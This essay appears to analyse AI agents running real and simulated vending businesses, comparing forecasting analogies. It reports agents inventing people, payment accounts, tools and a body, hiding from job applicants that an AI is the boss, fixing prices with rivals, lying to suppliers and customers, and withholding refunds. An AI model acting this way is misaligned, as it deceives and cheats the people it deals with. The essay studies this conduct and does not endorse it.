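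Claudius could search the web, write emails, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. It also had tools for keeping notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Andon Labs' staff played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The customers were Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave.

The founders of Andon Labs had already built a simulated shop, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave each model $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. A language model wrote the suppliers' emails, and a formula decided how much customers bought at each price. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its results varied widely. In one run it failed to stock the machine, declared the business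 closed, and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime.

### Five questions

For each of these questions, "yes" is the answer a shop's owner would want.

1. Does the shop end the trial with more money than it started with?
2. When customers ask for special prices and offer nothing in return, does the agent refuse more than half the time?
3. Does it go a month without giving anyone an invented payment detail, order, person or document?
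4. Does it go a month without claiming to have a body?
5. In a simulated year with rivals it can email, does it avoid proposing fixed prices and lying to them?

Claudius had no rivals, so only the simulation provides evidence on the fifth question. The questions cover capability, disposition and type of error, which would normally need separate weights. With so few events, each set would be based on only one or two results, so this section uses one set for all the questions.

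### What each comparison predicts

Someone who compares Claudius with a program would reason from its instructions and scaffold. It is told to make a profit and can do arithmetic, so it should charge more than it paid. Its instructions call it a digital agent, so it should not claim a body. The part of the instructions that Anthropic has published doesn't mention discounts, so the comparison gives no prediction about them. The shop's history doesn't fit in the context window, so the agent will sometimes lack a fact it needs and get it wrong. The common cause is clear here, because the agent runs inside ordinary software with a limited memory.

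For the human comparison, the supposed common cause is the human text the model learned from, so the source is a shopkeeper as people write about shopkeepers. This shopkeeper sells for more than he paid, turns down most requests for a special price, and knows where his customers should send their money. He usually deals fairly with rivals, if only because fixing prices is illegal. He also has a body and talks about it, so the agent may talk as if it had one too.

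The trained-animal comparison applies because both the animal and the agent learn from rewards, so its predictions depend on what training rewarded. Claudius had been trained as an assistant, presumably with rewards for answers that people liked. Customers like discounts, and people usually like a complete answer more than an admission of ignorance, so the comparison predicts "no" to the first three questions. Developers normally also reward a model for saying that it is an AI, which suggests that Claudius won't claim to have a body. An agent that has learned to please people also seems unlikely to cheat its rivals.

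### The first month

Claudius lost money. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. It only once raised a price because of high demand.

Claudius also gave out many discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. An employee asked why it offered staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point, announced it would end the codes, and was offering them again within days. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for help with making harmful substances. For a time it told customers to pay into a made-up account on Venmo, a payment service.

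On 31 March Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. It also claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, to sign its contract. The next morning it said that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to the company's security staff.

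Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned there that somebody had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. After that it stopped claiming to be one. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered.

| Question | Answer | Program | Human shopkeeper | Trained animal |
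|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with more money | No | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Refuses most requests for special prices | No | Silent | Wrong | Right |
| Invents nothing | No | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Never claims a body | No | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Deals fairly with rivals | Not tested | – | – | – |

All these predictions were reconstructed after the results were known, so they illustrate the method but don't test it. Hindsight makes it easy to choose the version of a comparison that fits the results. Someone who had pictured a real, honest shopkeeper, instead of a character in human writing, would have expected the agent to tell the truth about its body and been wrong on all four questions. The idea that training in helpfulness caused the discounts also comes from Anthropic's account, written after the trial.

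The comparison to a program may have led to a correct prediction about invented details, but for the wrong reason. In the simulation, Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.17) between the day a model's memory filled up and the day it stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. The trouble usually began when a model treated the expected delivery date as proof that the goods had arrived.

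A forecaster could also have ignored the comparisons and used the simulation's record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had increased its net worth in three of five runs, so a modest profit would have seemed likely. But the simulated customers could only buy or not buy. Customers in the office could also ask for discounts, and they caused much of the damage.

### From marks to weights

To turn the marks into weights, let each comparison give a probability of 0.8 to the answer it predicted and 0.2 to the other. The discounts helped to cause the losses, so counting both would score one habit twice, and the second question is left out. The products are

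- program: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032
- human shopkeeper: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032
- trained animal: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128

The weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are two thirds for the animal comparison and one sixth for each of the other two. Guessing by coin flip would have scored 0.125, so the animal comparison leads mainly because the other two did badly.

The later trials are a fairer test if these weights stay fixed. The predictions also stay the same, except in the program comparison. In the second phase, a rule required approval for financial decisions and banned margins under 50%, so the program comparison predicts that the agent will refuse most requests. In the simulation with rivals, the model's instructions are to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A program that followed this literally would fix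 prices if that was profitable. The table gives the probability of "yes" under each comparison, the weighted average, and the result.

| Question | Program | Human | Animal | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with more money | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 | Yes, in Anthropic's offices |
| Refuses most requests for special treatment | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 | No |
| Invents nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.30 | No |
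| Never claims a body | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.70 | Yes, as far as anyone has reported |
| Deals fairly with rivals | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 | No, for Claude Opus 4.6 |

These probabilities also come from someone who knew the results, but the fixed weights and the 0.8 rule leave less room to adjust them.

### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the shop's second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced the old model. Claudius also got tools to see what it had paid for each item, browse the web, look up past dealings with customers, and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets. The business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped having weeks that lost money.

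After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but the agents became generous in other ways. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic says it shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect when one copy of a model checks another's work.

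Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at several companies. The machines had sold over $14,000 of goods without making a meaningful profit. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck, and sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Andon Labs remarks that a human would never offer the truck at that price. Reminding an agent of its profit goal often got it to pursue that goal again, which someone who thought of the agent as an animal to be trained would not have expected.

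Agents continued to make things up. One running on GPT-5 described in detail a tool it didn't have, for filling an Amazon shopping cart, and kept insisting that it had the tool when questioned. Another, on a smaller OpenAI model, named four members of a pricing team that didn't exist. Andon Labs says that in practically all the deception it found, an agent made something up to please a customer. This supports both the prediction drawn from the animal comparison and the reason behind it. Agents also made simpler errors. Cash once reported $2,649.20 of sales toward a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too little.

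Anthropic reports no further cases of the agent claiming to be human in the second phase. This is weak evidence, because the first episode lasted about two days and nobody knows what caused it.

In 2026 Andon Labs gave another Claude agent, Luna, a real shop to run in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports a budget of $100,000 and a lease at $7,500 a month. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna did not tell applicants at the start of interviews that their boss would be an AI. When one applicant asked whether he would speak to a human during the process, Luna said no. Luna answered truthfully when asked but left out something most applicants would want to know.

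Luna kept poor records. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that it forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day and told callers it had ordered tea, which the shop doesn't sell. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) describes how Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgot it and had to be reminded. A human manager might be lax about such a policy, but would probably remember writing it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays a report by SFGate, says that by September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. The founders had not expected a profit, so the losses are weak evidence of how well Luna sets prices.

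### Competing with rivals

The current simulation, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year. Its additions include dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a version called the Arena, several agents each run a machine at the same location and can email one another.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ended its simulated year with an average of $8,017.59, compared with $5,478.16 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. In the Arena, it got three rivals to agree on prices of $2.50 and $3.00. Futurism reports that it congratulated itself when the price of water went up, and that it sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors desperate for stock. Inc. quotes Andon Labs' finding that it lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers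 about refunds. In one case, it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay.

Claudius had been a pushover, so a forecaster who relied on the first phase would have expected nearly the opposite of what happened. The animal comparison failed here because of its assumption about the reward. If later training rewarded high scores on long tasks more than pleasing a customer, the same comparison would predict hard bargaining and reward hacking. But a forecaster would have needed to know about any such change beforehand, and developers publish few details of what they reward.

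Later models have not followed a steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors, showed none of their other misconduct, and earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If only cartels count as unfair dealing, a forecast of 0.70 for fair dealing was about right for Opus 4.8 but far too high for Fable 5, so the same weights can't give good forecasts for both models.

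In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In the Arena it faced GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model with public weights. All three bought drinks at $1.50, and Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Reece (2026). Over the whole trial Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one, according to Vending Times (2026). TechFeed adds that Opus 5 dropped a deal with Kimi and did not tell it for a week. Opus 5 also offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It did not falsely promise refunds, but it ignored complaints that called for a refund.

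### How the fixed weights did

The forecasts gave probabilities of 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.70 to what happened on the first four questions. The product is about 0.118, compared with 0.063 for coin flips, so the combined forecast did better than guessing even though it favored the wrong outcome on profit. On the fifth question, it gave only 0.30 to what Opus 4.6 did. Including that question lowers the product to 0.035, compared with 0.031 for coin flips, which removes nearly all of the advantage.

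The one-sixth weight on the program comparison was too low for rivals, since taking the instructions literally gave the right prediction for Opus 4.6, though it would have given the wrong one for GPT-5.5. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Its source is a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has an interest in the result but was citing Andon Labs. If the report is accurate, the instructions alone don't produce the misconduct, and the models' training must account for part of the difference.

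### What changed between the trials

Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions between the two office phases, so we can't credit the improvement to any one of them. Someone who thinks of the agent as a program will point to the cost figures and compulsory checks, while someone who thinks of it as a shopkeeper will say that a more able one took over. The improvement is harder to explain by comparing the agent to an animal, because nobody had trained the new models specifically to run shops. Anthropic counts the compulsory procedures among its most effective changes and thinks Cash may have been a hindrance. To separate the causes, someone would have to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones.

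Claudius's job had also become easier because Anthropic's employees had grown tired of pressing it for deals. According to Slashdot, Wall Street Journal reporters who tried the shop in their newsroom manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. The "yes" for profit therefore applies to customers who had mostly lost interest in cheating the shop.

The move from the office to the simulation changed even more. Claudius dealt with people who wanted favours, while the models in the Arena dealt with rivals and were told to do whatever it took. A person who is honest at work may bluff in a board game, and Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was in a simulation. Its conduct there may be a poor guide to how it would treat a real competitor. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies, according to TechFeed, that nobody has shown that models can reliably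 tell a benchmark from a real business.

Days before Andon Labs published the broken agreements, Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models. Both findings could be correct, since they come from different situations. Running Opus 5 in the Arena with an added instruction that forbids price agreements would help show how much its conduct there depends on the wording of its instructions.
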